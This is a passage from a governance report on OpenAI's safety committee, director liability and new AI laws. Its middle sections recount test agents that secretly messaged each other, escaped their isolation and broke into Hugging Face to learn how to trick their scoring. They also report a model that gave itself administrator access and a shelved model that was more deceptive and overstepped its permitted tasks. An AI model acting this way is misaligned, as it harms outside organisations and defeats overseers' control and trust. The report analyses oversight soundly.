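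This is the best public evidence that the committee's power works, and Kolter gave it under oath. But he had a reason to present his own committee as effective, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait for better safeguards would both count as delays. The lack of resistance may mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays that caused them little trouble.

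The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. If a model has to wait while the committee gathers data for its final review, in practice OpenAI needs the committee's approval to release it. Anthropic appears to have published nothing comparable about its board's safety committee or its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's oversight faced a much harder test in the summer of 2026, when the company was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using problems so difficult that some may have no solution. The models ran as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, get online and break into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, identified about 1,200 agents that had used an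 improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | The SSC's known role |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access | None disclosed |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping them was unnecessary | None disclosed |
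| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service; staff made repairs and resumed the tests | None disclosed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | None disclosed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | None disclosed |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI received a security alert, traced the attack to its own models and said so publicly | Oversaw the review and received briefings on new controls |

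On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own models were responsible. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. OpenAI had tools that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running them on these tests. It estimated that the current version of these tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

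The SSC's first known involvement came after the damage. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the committee was overseeing the review and that staff were regularly briefing it on stricter controls and their impact. A week later the company promised to go through the completed review with the committee. OpenAI didn't mention the SSC in its public accounts of 18 August, 26 August and 1 September. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July because the investigation was still under way.

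Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Kolter heard about the signs in May and June, or whether the committee had any say in resuming the tests. Not For Private Gain noted that one employee admitted "related incidents have been happening for a while". If so, either the committee knew and let the testing continue, or staff hadn't told it. The second seems more likely, because OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

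OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, for an independent review, and METR praised the company for setting an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so they could explain what the agents did in the worst week, but not why staff had earlier decided that the tests could continue. The main published investigation of those decisions is OpenAI's own.

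Outside review was useful in correcting OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI first said the agents were after the answers to the test, but METR and Redwood found that they could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could trick it. An equally independent review of the staff's decisions might correct OpenAI's account of those too, and the SSC was the obvious body to commission one.

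OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond and who can stop or restart a test. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The published plan doesn't say when the SSC must hear of a problem. A simple rule would require OpenAI to tell Kolter within a day whenever a model escapes its test environment, and to get the committee's consent before resuming the tests.

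### Can five part-time members oversee OpenAI?

Not For Private Gain doubts that the SSC has the time or staff for its job. Its members are part-time directors, most with demanding jobs elsewhere. The campaigners found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the business, although it had hired people to make grants. In an interview reported by Fortune in November 2025, Kolter described the committee's remit as "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which covers everything from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm users' mental health.

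The committee may have help that isn't publicly known, because OpenAI Group PBC has to lend staff to the Foundation and the contract covering this is secret. More staff might not have helped in July if nobody had told them about the message board. But a few full-time researchers could have read the incident logs themselves, which part-time directors can't reasonably do. They would also have had time to ask why OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running on a hacking test.

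Paul Christiano joined the committee two weeks after OpenAI published its investigation. In a personal statement (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He also said the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, it is hard to give the SSC much credit, because outsiders can verify little of its work.

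Important evidence for the committee emerged during Christiano's first months. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that another internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, had used material left over from the agents' activity to give itself administrator access during a separate test. OpenAI said in September that Astra itself was not involved in the Hugging Face incident and was its most aligned model to date. Both statements can be true, but anyone reviewing Astra's release needed to know about the related model's behaviour, and it is unclear whether the SSC did.

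In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside research organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for such assessments yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. The assessors would help the SSC most if they could take concerns to Kolter without first clearing them with managers.

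### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan for an October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting accurately on its work.

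OpenAI has not said whether the SSC took part in the decision. In its November account of how it manages risk, it says only that the committee may oversee such decisions. The public explanation came from Jain, an employee, which suggests that managers made the decision themselves. The same seems true of the two-week training pause described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and of OpenAI's decision to restart its largest training run on 28 August.

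These decisions reflect well on OpenAI's managers, since the delays were expensive. The SSC may also have influenced them without acting, because managers who expect it to refuse a release have a reason to withdraw the model first. But managers can end a voluntary delay on their own, perhaps when a competitor is about to release something better. The committee's record matters most when managers wanted to go ahead with a release.

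### Public mission reports

OpenAI could fill many of these gaps in its annual report. Its agreements with California and Delaware require the PBC to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating progress towards its mission, whereas Delaware law requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. As of early September 2026, OpenAI had not published the first report, which was due around the end of October, a year after the restructuring.

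The agreements let OpenAI decide what counts as progress, so it could fill the report with the Foundation's grants. Not For Private Gain asked for more useful details: the wording of the SSC's contractual powers, an account of each time the committee delayed a model or required a safeguard, and figures for its staff and funding. The campaigners also want to know what the committee heard before the Hugging Face attack and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

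OpenAI could reasonably withhold some technical details that would help attackers, but the dates and outcomes of the committee's decisions would rarely help them. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well such companies govern themselves because they are "not required to make very much public". Congress can press them for more. Andy Ogles (2026), who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Altman ten days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. He wanted to make test environments more secure and improve public trust in how companies run them.

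### When are directors liable for poor oversight?

Courts rarely hold directors liable for failing to notice a danger. Under a Delaware doctrine named after the 1996 case *Caremark*, a plaintiff must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system for learning about serious problems or by knowingly ignoring the warnings of a system they had. A poorly designed system or an honest misjudgment isn't enough to show bad faith. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility, so the doctrine could also apply to an executive in charge of AI safety.

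The best-known recent example is Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Stockholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 the Court of Chancery let their oversight claims go ahead. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and no rule required managers to report safety problems to the directors. The stockholders also alleged that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem.

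Two months later the parties settled for $237.5 million, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing rather than to the victims' families, because this kind of suit seeks compensation for harm to the company. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation or product safety. The case shows that judges will take a neglected safety duty seriously, but that directors may lose very little personally.

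OpenAI and Anthropic have safety committees and regular safety reports, so it would be hard to argue that their directors made no attempt at oversight. OpenAI Group PBC is slightly more exposed to that claim because the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation. If the PBC's directors assumed that the SSC was handling safety, stockholders could argue that the PBC's board had no oversight system of its own.

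A claim that OpenAI's directors ignored warnings before the Hugging Face attack would probably fail, since there is no evidence that the warnings reached them. But all of them now know that the company's agents can escape and attack outsiders. If this happened again and the directors had never checked whether managers had fixed the problem, a claim of bad faith would be much stronger.

Proving what directors knew has also become harder. Stockholders usually ask to inspect a company's records before bringing an oversight claim. Since March 2025, Delaware has largely limited these inspections to formal records, such as minutes and papers given to the board. If staff discussed a danger only in messages to one another, stockholders might never see those messages.

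### Who could sue?

If an AI company's directors ignore repeated reports that its model can help people make biological weapons, any claim that they failed in their oversight duties belongs to the company. Ordinarily, a stockholder has to bring that claim on the company's behalf. Members of the public can't, though anyone the model injured could try suing the company itself for damages.

At OpenAI, investors such as Microsoft could bring the claim but would have little reason to unless the neglect had cost them money. The Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the PBC, has a better reason because its purpose is to protect the mission. However, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be deciding whether to sue themselves.

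The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the most realistic check on OpenAI's directors. They can sue the OpenAI Foundation's directors for neglecting its charitable purpose, and California can ask a court to enforce its agreement with the Foundation. Neither attorney general needs to show that investors lost money.

No attorney general has that kind of authority over Anthropic's directors, because no charity controls the company. Its stockholders can sue, but to challenge how the directors balanced safety against profit, they now need shares worth $2 million between them, which a pension fund could easily have. It is less clear whether this threshold also applies to a claim that directors ignored a danger altogether. The directors' legal protection for balancing decisions would be of little use against such a claim, because it covers only informed decisions.

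The Long-Term Benefit Trust is poorly placed to sue Anthropic's directors over how they balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit, since its only share has no economic value. It would do better to replace the directors it chose. If the trustees failed to do so, Anthropic's directors would be unlikely to want the company to sue the trustees for being too lenient with them. That would leave long-term stockholders to enforce the Trust's purpose.

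### What the new AI laws require

Delaware judges are more willing to find bad faith when directors knowingly let a company break the law than when they take a bad business risk. Until recently, few laws dealt specifically with the safety of advanced AI. Several now do, which could make oversight claims easier to win.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A public safety framework that covers internal governance; anonymous reporting for safety staff, with their reports going to directors and officers every quarter |
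| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A public safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties to California's and New York's, plus an independent audit every year |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025; the EU has been able to fine companies under the AI Act since August 2026 | Clear responsibility for overseeing serious risks, for example by a board committee, with enough staff, money and information to do the job |

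California's quarterly rule is the most useful American provision for directors because it gives them a source of information that managers don't fully control. An employee who thought OpenAI was wrong to continue its tests in June could have filed a report, and the PBC's directors would have had to receive it within about three months. Kolter, who receives the directors' safety papers, should then have seen it too. But three months would have been far too slow to prevent the attack.

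The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in SB 53. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the agents' attempts to hide their actions met that test. A law meant to catch early warnings should cover any case in which a model breaks into another organisation's systems.

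Maximum fines differ widely. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, a fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, 3% would be roughly $390 million. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

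Illinois may do more than New York to help boards, even if its fines turn out to be small. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state as the first to require annual independent audits of large developers. An auditor can find out whether staff have been ignoring the company's rules, which directors can't easily do themselves. The auditor should report directly to the SSC at OpenAI and to the safety and risk committee at Anthropic, so that managers can't soften the findings first.

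None of the three state laws specifies who should sit on a board or gives a safety committee the power to stop a release. They rely heavily on companies to write their own rules and follow them, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain considers the framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 for California and European law weaker than the company's main safety framework. For example, OpenAI commits to working with outside testers in the main framework but says only that it "may" seek their input in the newer one. OpenAI says it will keep using both, but it risks a California fine only if it breaks the newer one.

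*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses across the industry after scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practices in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for governance was 20%. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audits. A company that combined the best governance commitments from all twelve frameworks would have scored 75%, so most could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

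The researchers assessed companies' promises, not their behavior, and one researcher had led the work on the standard they used. Both companies' policies have changed since then. The low scores are still a concern, because a director or an attorney general can't easily show that a company broke a vague promise. Legislators could fix part of the problem by requiring each framework to name a body that can stop a release and to explain how that body learns about dangers.

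### Does corporate structure change what companies do?

All these checks assume that changing who has authority over a company changes its behaviour. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, published in November 2026 by the AI Now Institute, Lévesque tested that assumption on Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all claim to work for humanity's benefit. She described each company's legal structure and then compared their practices. If structure strongly affected conduct, the companies should have behaved differently, and OpenAI's conduct should have changed when its structure did.

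She found instead that all three put financial interests first, because AI costs so much to develop. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Such a company needs investors or lenders whatever is in its certificate of incorporation, and its directors know that a long delay could make both harder to find.

The comparison supports a warning against trusting a company because of its legal form, but it is weaker evidence that structure makes no difference. Three companies are a small sample, and OpenAI's structure changed while it was growing quickly and facing new competitors, so the effects are hard to separate. The newest safeguards have also had little time to work. OpenAI's agreements with the two states were about a year old when Lévesque published her report, and the Trust had first chosen a majority of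 Anthropic's directors only that April.

OpenAI's summer pause and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also count against the claim that financial interests always override safety, but they don't refute it, because another attack or a deceptive product could have cost OpenAI more than the delays did. A case in which overseers stopped a profitable release that managers wanted would be better evidence. Kolter's two formal delays might qualify, but outsiders can't include them in a comparison until OpenAI explains what they were.
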